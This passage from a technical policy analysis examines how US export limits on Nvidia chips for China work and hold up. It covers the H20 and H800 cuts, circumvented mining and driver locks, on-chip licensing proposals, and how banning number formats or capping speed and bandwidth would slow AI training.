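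The H20 has 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic throughput but is faster at some inference. Gupta and colleagues, who consider hardware controls futile, credit it with three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is far too high for peak arithmetic and too low for that inference. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, divides each chip's FP8 throughput by its memory bandwidth. An H100 must do about 590 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its circuits busy, and an H20 only 74. In Liu's example, a large DeepSeek model generating text for 64 users at once needs about 11 operations per byte, so both chips would spend most of that time waiting for memory, and the H20's memory is faster. Patel and colleagues find the H20 more than 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. In August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* still described the H20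 as available at scale.

Nvidia has used two methods to get gaming cards below a TPP of 4,800. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) lists 128 multiprocessors for the RTX 4090, and Nvidia left 114 of them working in the RTX 4090 D. This slows games as well as AI. In the RTX 5090 D, Nvidia kept all the cores and lowered only the matrix throughput, by 29%, so games run about as fast as on the RTX 5090. A second version in August 2025 also had less memory (24 GB) and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s.

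The data sheets give speeds, not methods, so outsiders can't tell from them which of these cuts sit in fuses and which in firmware.

### Two locks that did not hold

In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved the card's mining speed. Games still ran at full speed. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

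Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limiter. The company then put revised limiters into new versions of several other cards. By August 2021, mining software had brought those cards back to about 70% of full speed. Hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia later demanded that it remove the limiter. By May 2022, mining software had restored the cards to nearly 100%. Demand from miners collapsed only in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

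The second lock prevented RTX 4090 gaming cards in the same computer from copying data directly into each other's memory, so the data had to take a slower route through the computer's main memory. Gupta and colleagues explain that Nvidia's driver imposed this restriction, not the hardware. In 2024 Tiny Corp., an American startup that builds AI computers, published a modified driver that removed it. The researchers warn that such drivers could make Chinese data centres built from gaming cards more effective, though they don't measure by how much.

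Removing a software lock can only enable capabilities the hardware already has. The RTX 4090 has no NVLink connectors, so even without the lock its traffic goes through a PCIe slot at 64 GB/s, less than a sixth of the H800's link speed.

Both cases involved consumer cards with many owners, some of whom had money to gain or enjoyed the challenge. Data-centre chips have fewer owners, but some are large companies with skilled engineers and much more at stake. No comparable unlocking of an A800, H800 or H20 appears to have become public. This is consistent with the cuts being permanent, but a company that had unlocked one of these chips would also have good reason to keep it secret.

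### What a laboratory can check

Under the January 2026 policy for H200-class chips, every shipment to China needs a certificate from an independent laboratory before it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States and to do the testing there. The laboratory may have no stake in any party to the sale and may earn nothing from the export beyond its fee. It must confirm that the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the licence application states. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time.

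The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. The rule does not set the sample's size, but size matters if someone has mixed faster chips into a shipment. If 1% of the chips are the faster kind and the laboratory tests 100 at random, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a maker has misdescribed the whole model, testing one chip is enough to reveal it.

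Such a test can establish what a chip does with the firmware and driver installed that day, but showing that the chip could never do more is much harder. An RTX 4090 tested with Nvidia's own driver would have shown no direct copying between cards, which would have been correct until someone changed the driver. Under the rule, the laboratory confirms the stated capabilities but does not have to try to break a limit. A test before export also cannot reveal who uses the chip afterwards or for what.

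Reversible cuts are a small problem for the H200, because Nvidia sells it to China at full speed. They matter more for chips that Nvidia slows enough to avoid needing a licence, such as the RTX 5090 D, but the laboratory requirement does not apply to those chips.

### Limits that depend on the user or the use

The cuts described so far slow a chip for every buyer. Some researchers want chips that run at full speed for approved users and slow down or stop for others. Ansari reviews the literature up to early 2026 and rates 20 hardware-level ways to govern AI computing on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Most of the deployable ones, such as cloud companies' billing records, inspections and export controls, work outside the chip.

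Location checks are the on-chip control closest to being used. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a customer in China could still use one in Malaysia remotely.

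Licensing would go further by requiring the chip to have a signed digital permit, renewed at intervals. In one proposal, an expired permit would reduce the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops an essential circuit when its allowance of computation runs out. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari finds no working prototype and puts these designs in the research stage. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to spread. Even if work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034, and older chips would be unaffected.

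A chip that restricted training but allowed other uses would also have to distinguish training from those uses. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic, but this was in data centres where nobody was trying to fool the classifiers. Ansari knows of no systematic test against users who disguise their work. Users did disguise their work from the mining limiter, which had the easier task of recognising only one well-known calculation.

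One proposal would limit the links between chips. A chip could communicate quickly with an approved group of chips but at less than 1 GB/s with all others, so that nobody could assemble a large training cluster without permission. Ansari rates chip-level versions of this limit as speculative. He also notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, which makes a limit on links less useful.

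All these designs let someone switch off another country's computers. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown, more serious than the engineering problems. It also gives buyers a reason to prefer chips without such a switch.

### Buying more chips

Even a permanent cut limits only the individual chip. In FP8, about seven H20s match the peak throughput of one H100. Together they use up to 2,800 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and need more servers and cabling, but they have 672 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80. A buyer with enough money and electricity can therefore increase total computing power by adding slower chips, though this costs more and requires more coordination between chips.

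Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China before the 2023 rule stopped the sales, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited by Fierce Electronics. Individual companies can still run short of chips. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the actual number to just over 2,000.

To limit quantity, a government has to count chips as well as measure their performance, as the January 2026 policy does with its cap of half the US volume. Chips weak enough to need no licence, such as the RTX Pro 5500, have no such cap.

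## What would training lose if number formats were restricted?

Export rules do not forbid any number format today, so nobody has directly measured how such a ban would affect training. Published chip speeds and training experiments allow an estimate. Banning short formats such as BF16 and FP8 would slow training, while banning long formats such as FP32 and FP64 would cause larger rounding errors, which software can often correct.

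### A chip without short formats

Nvidia's A100 allows a fair comparison of number formats because the same chip runs many of them. NVIDIA (2020) gives its peak speed as 19.5 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 312 trillion in BF16. TF32, a format the company introduced with this chip, reaches 156 trillion. The chip reads TF32 inputs from memory as FP32 numbers, ignores 13 of their 23 fraction bits when multiplying, and adds the products in FP32. INT8, which stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, reaches 624 trillion.

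The table applies these speeds to training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of text, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The calculation assumes 1,000 A100s that sustain 40% of their peak speed.

| Format | Peak speed (trillion operations/s) | Training time | Bytes per number in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 19.5 | 2.9 years | 4 |
| TF32 | 156 | 134 days | 4 |
| BF16 | 312 | 67 days | 2 |
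| INT8 | 624 | 33 days | 1 |

Training in FP32 on an A100 takes sixteen times as long as in BF16, but only a factor of two comes from the length of the numbers. The chip's ordinary cores reach 39 trillion operations per second in BF16, twice their FP32 speed. The other factor of eight comes from the matrix circuits, which do not multiply full FP32 numbers. A rule that banned BF16 and FP16 but allowed TF32 would only double the training time compared with BF16, because TF32 runs on the matrix circuits. Its drafters would have to decide whether TF32 is a long format, because it takes up 32 bits in memory, or a short one, because the chip multiplies only 11 significant bits, as in FP16.

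The differences in actual training speed would be somewhat smaller than the differences in peak speed. Slower circuits spend less time waiting for data, so a run in FP32 would reach a higher utilisation than one in BF16. For the same reason, the speedup from INT8 would be less than a factor of two, and INT8 also needs extra steps to fit the numbers into its narrow range.

Long formats also need more memory, mainly for activations. With Adam, the usual method of updating weights, the software commonly stores four FP32 numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. These take up 16 bytes, or 192 gigabytes for the 12-billion-parameter model. A BF16 run adds a 2-byte working copy of each weight, which brings the total to 216 gigabytes, slightly more than FP32 needs. But the software also has to keep activations until the backward pass, and these are twice as large in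 FP32. In a layer 5,000 numbers wide, a text of 8,192 tokens produces 41 million activations, which take up 82 megabytes in BF16 and 164 in FP32. A model stores many such sets at once. A developer who runs out of memory can discard activations and recalculate them later, which requires up to a third more arithmetic.

On newer chips a ban on short formats would cost more. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, list the peak speeds of Nvidia's recent chips. Divided by each chip's BF16 speed, they come to:

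| | A100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| BF16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FP8 | none | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
| FP4 | none | 4 | 6.2 | 8.8 |

From the B200 to Rubin, the newest generation, Nvidia raised BF16 speed by less than 80% but nearly quadrupled FP8 and FP4 speed. Developers limited to BF16 would miss most of that speedup.

### Why training tolerates coarse numbers

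Training is noisy even with exact arithmetic, because each update to the weights comes from a small random sample of the text. Rounding errors add a little more noise, and if they are random they largely cancel over many updates. They do harm when they are always in the same direction or erase small numbers. Developers therefore use short formats where errors cancel and long ones where they would build up, a practice called mixed-precision training.

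Training still needs long formats because short ones can lose small updates to the weights. Suppose a weight is 1 and each update should add 0.001. BF16 has no value between 1 and 1.0078, so the chip rounds each result back to 1, and the weight is still 1 after a thousand updates. In FP32 it would have reached 2. The software therefore applies updates to an FP32 master copy and makes a new rounded copy for the multiplications.

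With only four bits, the numbers also need careful scaling. For example, a block might contain 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05. FP4's largest value is 6, so the software divides the block by 0.8/6, which gives 6, 2.25 and 0.375. These round to 6, 2 and 0.5. Multiplying them by 0.8/6 then gives 0.80, 0.27 and 0.07, which is coarse but usable. If the block also contained an outlier of 80, the divisor would be a hundred times as large and the other three numbers would all round to zero.

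Smaller blocks limit this damage to fewer numbers. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers, each with a scale factor that must be a power of two. As *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* explains, Nvidia's format uses blocks of 16 with a finer FP8 scale factor, plus one FP32 factor for the whole matrix. This keeps the largest number in each block at nearly FP8 precision.

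Nvidia also spreads outliers with a Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of numbers by sums and differences of them. With two numbers, (*a*, *b*) becomes (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*)/√2, so an outlier of 8 beside a 0 turns into two values of about 5.7. If the software transforms both inputs of a multiplication, the result stays the same, because

(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)(*c* − *d*)/2 = *ac* + *bd*

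Another technique, stochastic rounding, keeps rounding errors from accumulating in one direction. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.25 into 2, but stochastic rounding turns it into 3 a quarter of the time and into 2 otherwise, so the results average 2.25. Nvidia uses it only for gradients, where a consistent bias does the most damage, and rounds weights and activations to the nearest value.

All this takes extra work, some of it in longer formats, so a four-bit run never gains the full speed of its four-bit circuits.

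### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text. (Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to a well-known law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022. They trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that fewer bits act like fewer parameters:

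loss = *A* × *N*ₑ^(−*α*) + *B* × *D*^(−*β*) + *E*

Here *D* is the number of tokens, and *A*, *B*, *E*, *α* and *β* are fitted constants. *N*ₑ is the effective number of parameters. It equals the real number *N* multiplied by three factors, one each for the precision of the weights, the activations and the stored results of attention (the step that compares tokens with one another). Each factor has the form

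1 − e^(*n* − *P*/*γ*)

where *P* is the number of bits, and *n* and *γ* are constants that express how sensitive that part of the model is.

At 8 bits, the fitted constants give factors of 0.93 for weights, 0.89 for activations and almost 1 for attention. Their product is 0.83, so a 12-billion-parameter model performs like one with about 10 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the factors are 0.70, 0.33 and 0.83, and their product is 0.19. The same model then performs like one with 2.3 billion parameters, mainly because the factor for activations is so low.

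These factors determine whether a shorter format saves time once the developer makes up for the lost quality with a larger model. An 8-bit model needs 1.2 times as many parameters to match a 16-bit one, but each operation takes half as long, so training takes 60% of the time. A 4-bit model needs 5.2 times as many parameters and each operation takes a quarter as long, so training takes 30% longer than in BF16. According to this law, losing 8-bit formats would make training take about 1.7 times as long, while losing 4-bit formats would not slow it. Kumar and colleagues therefore put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits.

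They caution that the constants depend on the model and the data, and only the trend should carry over. They fitted the law to models of at most 220 million parameters, using whole-number formats and simple scaling, and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. Better rounding methods could make four-bit training reduce model quality much less than the law predicts, and researchers later found some such methods.

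*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, replaced the bit count with a format's exponent bits *X* and fraction bits *M*. From 366 runs they derived an extra loss that comes on top of the ordinary 16-bit loss:

extra loss = (*D*^*β* / *N*^*α*) × log₂(block size) / (*γ* × (*X* + 0.5)^*δ* × (*M* + 0.5)^*ν*)

Exponent bits were slightly more valuable than fraction bits. The extra loss from low precision grows with the number of tokens while the ordinary loss shrinks, so at a given precision there is a point beyond which more text makes the model worse. That point comes later for larger models, longer formats and smaller blocks. The most cost-effective precision lies between 4 and 8 bits, a wider range than in the earlier law. However, the test conditions were gentle, because only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication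 was rounded, in the combination that hurt the model least. A chip reaches its full low-precision speed only when both inputs are short.

*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved the optimum down to about 4 bits. Its method applies a Hadamard transform before rounding and, in the backward pass, ignores the gradients of numbers that rounding changed too much. In models of up to 800 million parameters, it raised the effective share of parameters at 4 bits to 0.70, compared with 0.19 under the constants of Kumar and colleagues. There was no loss at 8 bits.

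QuEST's optimum applies to running the finished model. To match a 16-bit model's quality, the developer needs 1.43 times as many parameters, but each takes a quarter of the compute, so running the model takes 36% as much compute. Training gains nothing, because QuEST does the backward pass in 16 bits. The forward pass is a third of the arithmetic, so even if it runs four times as fast, the larger model takes about 7% longer to train than the 16-bit model.

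Short number formats can help inference even on chips without circuits for them. Software can store the weights in a few bits and expand them to BF16 just before multiplication, which reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared three models whose weights take up the same memory: 4 billion parameters in BF16, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model did best on text-generation tasks and ran on standard hardware using lookup tables. Since memory bandwidth often limits inference, a ban on short formats would affect inference much less than pretraining.

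Such a ban would still indirectly hurt developers who train in BF16 and round the model afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding does more damage to models trained on more text per parameter, and less to models trained in low precision.

### Trials of four-bit training

Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in NVFP4 and once in FP8. These runs were much larger than any used to fit the scaling laws. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end, as the software made smaller updates to the model's weights.

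A gap of 1.5% is larger than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly with scale. By the DeepMind law, a model of this size needs roughly twice the compute to lower its loss by that much. This estimate is rough because the law comes from other models and other text, but it suggests that the gap could cancel much of FP4's speed advantage over FP8. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for the final phase of training reduces the gap.

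The test scores look better for FP4:

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 59.9 | 57.4 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 59.1 | 55.9 |

The FP4 model's average programming score is 5% lower than the FP8 model's, which Nvidia suspects is noise. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained one model three times with the same recipe, and its average programming score varied by about 6%. Chance could therefore explain the difference.

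The run depended on keeping some calculations out of four-bit arithmetic. When Nvidia used FP4 in every linear layer (the layers that multiply by a matrix of weights), training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and rose sharply. Nvidia kept BF16 for the attention calculations and for 16% of the linear layers, mostly those at the end of the network. The loss also rose when the engineers removed any one of the stabilising techniques partway through.

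Agrusa and colleagues, who work mainly at Nvidia and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, compared several recipes for NVFP4 training. They trained two models on up to 1 trillion tokens each: one with 8 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 3 billion of its 32 billion parameters for each token. They combined Nvidia's recipe with several newer techniques. One of these, Four Over Six, chooses whether to scale the largest number in each block to 6 or to 4, because FP4 has no values between 4 and 6 and large numbers that fall in that gap have large rounding errors.

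The combined recipe's final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16's for the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for the larger one. It improved on Nvidia's recipe by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, several times the variation between identical runs. It still required keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16. With every layer in FP4, the smaller model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weak recipes often looked better at first.

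This is a problem for the evidence from China. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained three models at Huawei on only 50 billion tokens each. They compared MXFP4, NVFP4 and Huawei's own HiFloat4, in which 64 numbers share 32 bits of scaling information arranged in three levels. HiFloat4 uses 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4, but covers a much wider range. The table shows how much each format's final loss, in its best configuration, exceeded that of a BF16 run.

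| Model | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Llama3-8B | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |

Taghian and colleagues put more weight on how many extra techniques each format needed than on HiFloat4's small lead over NVFP4, which could be chance. HiFloat4 needed only a Hadamard transform, and stochastic rounding made it worse. MXFP4 needed both the transform and stochastic rounding, plus a way of choosing scale factors that avoids cutting off large values. NVFP4 needed both, plus its scale factor for the whole matrix, without which training diverged. Nvidia regards that factor as part of the format, so some of HiFloat4's advantage depends on whether the factor counts as an extra technique.

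Huawei used FP4 in all linear layers except the first and last steps of the model, a stricter test than Nvidia's. But Huawei's runs were a sixth as long as the one in which the 8-billion-parameter NVFP4 model diverged. HiFloat4 may avoid that failure, or the runs may have been too short for it to appear.

No Ascend chip has HiFloat4 circuits yet, so the researchers simulated all three formats in BF16. This gives the same losses as real FP4 circuits would, so Huawei can test whether its format works for training before it has a chip that runs it. All three studies cover only pretraining, and both research papers leave four-bit post-training to future work.

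### A chip without long formats

Language-model developers would lose almost nothing if FP64 were removed, since even FP32 keeps about seven decimal digits, far more than is useful given the noise in the gradients. Between the B200 and the B300, Nvidia itself cut FP64 throughput from 37 trillion to 1.2 trillion operations per second and raised FP4 throughput from 9,000 trillion to 14,000 trillion.

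Scientific simulation is different because it often subtracts nearly equal numbers and repeats the calculation over many steps. For example, FP32 cannot store 1.000000123 exactly, so subtracting 1 gives 0.000000119, which is 3% too small. FP64 gets the difference right to about nine digits. In a model of the weather or of burning fuel, a 3% error in one step can affect every later step.

Losing FP32 for sums would also hurt training. A layer with 5,000 inputs adds up 5,000 products for each output. If a chip keeps adding 1 to a sum in BF16, the sum stops at 256, because the next value BF16 can represent is 258 and the chip rounds 257 down to 256. In FP32, the sum doesn't stop until about 16.8 million. Under a standard error bound that Uchino and colleagues use, the error from adding 5,000 products in FP32 is at most 0.03% of the sum of the products' absolute values. In BF16, the bound is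 larger than that sum, so it doesn't guarantee any accuracy.

Nvidia's FP4 circuits add up products in FP32, and the Tencent study also used FP32 sums when it simulated FP8 and shorter formats. The successes of FP8 and FP4 therefore don't show whether training would work on chips that add up products less precisely. TPP doesn't measure the precision of a chip's sums.

A developer could work around low-precision sums if the chip's ordinary cores still handled FP32. The matrix circuits would add up short stretches of products, and the ordinary cores would combine the results. With stretches of 128 products, an A100 running at full BF16 speed would have to add 1.2 trillion partial sums per second, about an eighth of what its ordinary cores can do in FP32. DeepSeek used a similar method to make sums more precise on its H800s.

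Software can also build long numbers out of short ones. FP32 has 24 significant bits and BF16 has 8, so a program can split each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers. It then multiplies every part of one matrix by every part of the other, which takes nine matrix multiplications, and adds the results in FP32. On a B200, this method, which Bayraktar (2025) described in a conference talk, allows up to 250 trillion FP32-quality operations per second, more than three times the chip's native FP32 speed of 75 trillion. In a weather-forecasting library, NVIDIA measured a 2.4-fold speedup for matrix products, with accuracy at least as good as native FP32.

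For FP64, researchers use the Ozaki scheme, named after Katsuhisa Ozaki. Its second version relies on the fact that remainders can identify a whole number. To multiply 17 by 23 using only small numbers, divide both by 7, 9 and 11 and keep the remainders:

| Divisor | Remainder of 17 | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

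You can calculate each remainder in the last column from just the two beside it. For the divisor 9, 8 × 5 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 4. The only number below 7 × 9 × 11 = 693 with the remainders 6, 4 and 6 is 391, the correct product.

The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. It scales the FP64 numbers to large integers, multiplies one pair of remainder matrices for each divisor and reconstructs the result. Remainders from divisors up to 256 fit into INT8, and the multiplications are exact. FP64 has 53 significant bits, so a product has up to 106, and the scheme needs 14 divisors to cover them. One FP64 matrix multiplication therefore takes at least 14 INT8 matrix multiplications.

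Nvidia has now cut INT8 as well, from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 150 trillion on the B300. Uchino and colleagues therefore adapted the scheme to FP8. Their version needs only 12 divisors, but FP8 can represent every whole number only up to 16, so the method splits each remainder in two and does three multiplications per divisor, or 36 in total. On a B300 this still allows up to 125 trillion FP64-quality operations per second, about a hundred times the chip's native FP64 speed. On Rubin the theoretical maximum is 486 trillion, but Nvidia advertises about 200 trillion because splitting the numbers and reconstructing the results also take time.

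The scheme could undo Nvidia's cut to the H800's FP64 speed, which is 1 trillion operations per second instead of the H100's 67 trillion. The H800 kept its full INT8 speed of 1,979 trillion. Dividing that by 14 gives a ceiling of 141 trillion FP64 operations per second, about twice the H100's speed with its FP64 circuits. A chip doesn't need FP64 circuits, either. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) does the multiplications in FP8 and replaces the remaining FP64 steps with whole-number arithmetic.

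Nvidia's rival AMD, which is keeping strong FP64 circuits in its coming MI430X, doubts that emulation is good enough for science. According to Dataconomy, an AMD engineer says emulation works for well-behaved problems, such as the standard supercomputer benchmark, but can fail in materials science and combustion, where small errors grow. AMD also finds that emulation uses about twice the memory and, according to TechBriefly (2026), mishandles special cases such as infinities and invalid results. Nvidia replies that some of these cases rarely matter in practice and that it has added checks for others. Its software can analyse the inputs and switch back to FP64 circuits when emulation offers no benefit, but this helps little on a chip with hardly any FP64 circuits.

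Emulation speeds up only matrix multiplication, and many simulations spend much of their time on other operations. An FP64 limit would still slow some scientific work, though less than the chip's specifications suggest.

### The slowdown from each missing format

Restricting number formats would slow AI training much only if the ban covered short formats. Software can combine short numbers to represent long ones, but it can't match the speed of short-format circuits on a chip that lacks them.

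The table estimates the slowdown in a model's linear layers on four generations of Nvidia chips. It takes as its starting point the fastest mix the evidence supports: FP8 on the H100, and on later chips FP4 for 84% of the work and FP8 for the sensitive 16%. (Nvidia kept these layers in BF16 but considers an 8-bit format possible.)

| Missing formats | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
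| FP64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FP4 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| FP4 and all 8-bit formats | 2 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Everything shorter than FP32, including TF32 | 30 | 100 | 140 | 230 |

These are upper estimates, because attention and other parts of the model run in longer formats anyway. The FP4 row is the least certain. If the sensitive layers have to stay in BF16, the loss on a B300 falls to 1.7, and on Rubin a run entirely in FP8 is faster than one that mixes FP4 with BF16. FP4's higher training loss reduces its value further. No AI developer would buy the chip in the last row.

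A ban on 8-bit formats would have the largest practical effect. Without its 8-bit circuits, an H200 would keep the same TPP of about 15,830 but train at roughly half the speed, so a government could make the chip much less useful without changing the threshold. The ban would have to cover INT8 as well as FP8. Agrusa and colleagues list several methods for training in INT8, and Panferov and colleagues found that 4-bit integers worked slightly better than FP4. The ban would apply only to chips within reach of US law, so Huawei could still build circuits for its own formats.

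## What would training lose if speed, memory bandwidth or links were restricted?

A ban on short number formats slows training because the remaining circuits do fewer operations per second. A rule can also limit that speed directly, or limit the memory bandwidth or links that supply the circuits with data. How much a developer loses depends on which of these was already the bottleneck.

### The roofline model

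Engineers find the bottleneck with the roofline model, which compares the time a task needs for arithmetic with the time it needs for moving data. A chip can usually do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time ≈ max(operations ÷ throughput, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

A task's operations divided by its bytes give its arithmetic intensity. Every chip has a threshold intensity, which is its throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. The H800 does 989 trillion BF16 operations per second and moves 3.35 trillion bytes, so its threshold is 295 operations per byte. Below that, the circuits wait for memory. Above it, faster memory makes no difference. (On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises and then goes flat, like a roof.)

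For most of a language model, the intensity depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives this for *B* tokens passing through a matrix with *D* inputs and *F* outputs. The chip does 2*BDF* operations and moves two bytes for every weight, input and output, so

intensity = *BDF* ÷ (*DF* + *BD* + *BF*)

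If *B* is much smaller than *D* and *F*, the intensity is roughly *B*, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for *B* tokens. Switching to FP8 doubles both the intensity and the chip's threshold, so the number of tokens needed to keep the circuits busy stays the same.

In pretraining, the whole text exists in advance, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Multiplying 4,096 tokens by a 7,000 × 7,000 matrix has an intensity of about 1,900, more than six times the H800's threshold. Halving the H800's memory bandwidth would not slow this multiplication. Generating text for a single user has an intensity of about 1, so the same cut would halve its speed.

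The table shows the highest BF16 speed the model allows, in trillions of operations per second. It leaves out attention.

| Tokens processed together | H800 | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one user) | 3.4 | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 32 | 107 | 128 | 154 | 256 |
| 128 | 429 | 148 | 614 | 1,024 |
| Thousands (pretraining) | 989 | 148 | 989 | 2,250 |

The H20 is faster than the H800 for work that does up to about 44 operations per byte moved to or from memory. Above that the H800 is faster, and from 295 operations per byte upwards it is 6.7 times as fast.

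Analysts disagree about how much memory bandwidth matters for training. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that training needs both high TPP and high memory bandwidth. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), treats processing speed as the usual bottleneck. The roofline model supports IFP's view for the large matrix multiplications of pretraining. Memory bandwidth does limit some steps, such as the weight update, but they are short. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek measured the update at 0.3 seconds of a 20-second training step.

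### One training run on four chips

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining takes 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations.

To turn this into chip-hours, we need the utilisation. Zhao and colleagues measured 39% of the H800's BF16 peak. They counted about 250 billion operations per token, including attention, whereas the rule counts 222 billion, so the matching figure for the rule is 35%. (Most of the multiplications ran in FP8. Measured against the FP8 peak, the share would be half as large.)

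Every chip in the table is assumed to reach 35% of its BF16 peak. Power per chip is the server's maximum power divided by its eight chips. IFP gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for an H200 server and 15.1 for a B300 server. In the table, H800 servers draw as much as H200 servers, and H20 servers draw 300 watts less per chip. The H800 and H20 rental prices, $2.00 and $0.80 an hour, come from *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company StepFun. IFP's median rental prices work out to $2.82 an hour for an H200 and $5.16 for a B300.

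| | H800 | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours (millions) | 2.6 | 17.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Chips needed to finish in 60 days | 1,830 | 12,200 | 1,830 | 800 |
| Power (megawatts) | 2.3 | 12 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Electricity (gigawatt-hours) | 3.4 | 17 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Rent at 2025 prices (millions of dollars) | 5.3 | 14 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

The prices come from two sources, so the safest comparisons are between the H20 and the H800, and between the H200 and the B300. Training on the H20 takes 6.7 times as many chip-hours as on the H800 but costs only 2.7 times as much, because the H20 rents for less per hour. The H20 is still a poor chip for pretraining, though the $14 million it would cost is a small sum for a large technology company.

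Chip-hours, electricity and rent are inversely proportional to utilisation. The H800 run would cost $7.4 million at 25% utilisation and $3.7 million at 50%. Assuming 35% for every chip probably overstates the H20's cost, because its slow circuits are easier to keep supplied with data. At 50%, the H20 run would cost about $10 million, but the chip would have to reach 94% of its BF16 peak to match the H800's cost at 35%. The assumption may understate the B300's cost. If its faster circuits spent more time waiting for data and utilisation fell to 25%, the run would cost $8.4 million, more than on H200s at 35%.

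Buying a cluster changes the comparison, because every extra chip also needs a network connection. IFP attributes 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster to servers, 19% to the network between them and 10% to energy. Matching the cluster's FP8 speed takes 2.25 times as many H200s. The servers then cost 1.23 times as much, the energy 1.5 times and the network 2.25 times. Weighted by those shares, the H200 cluster costs 1.45 times as much overall, close to IFP's estimate of around 50% more. With the same shares and StepFun's prices, an H20 cluster would cost roughly 3.7 times as much as an equally fast H800 cluster.

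### Generating text for post-training

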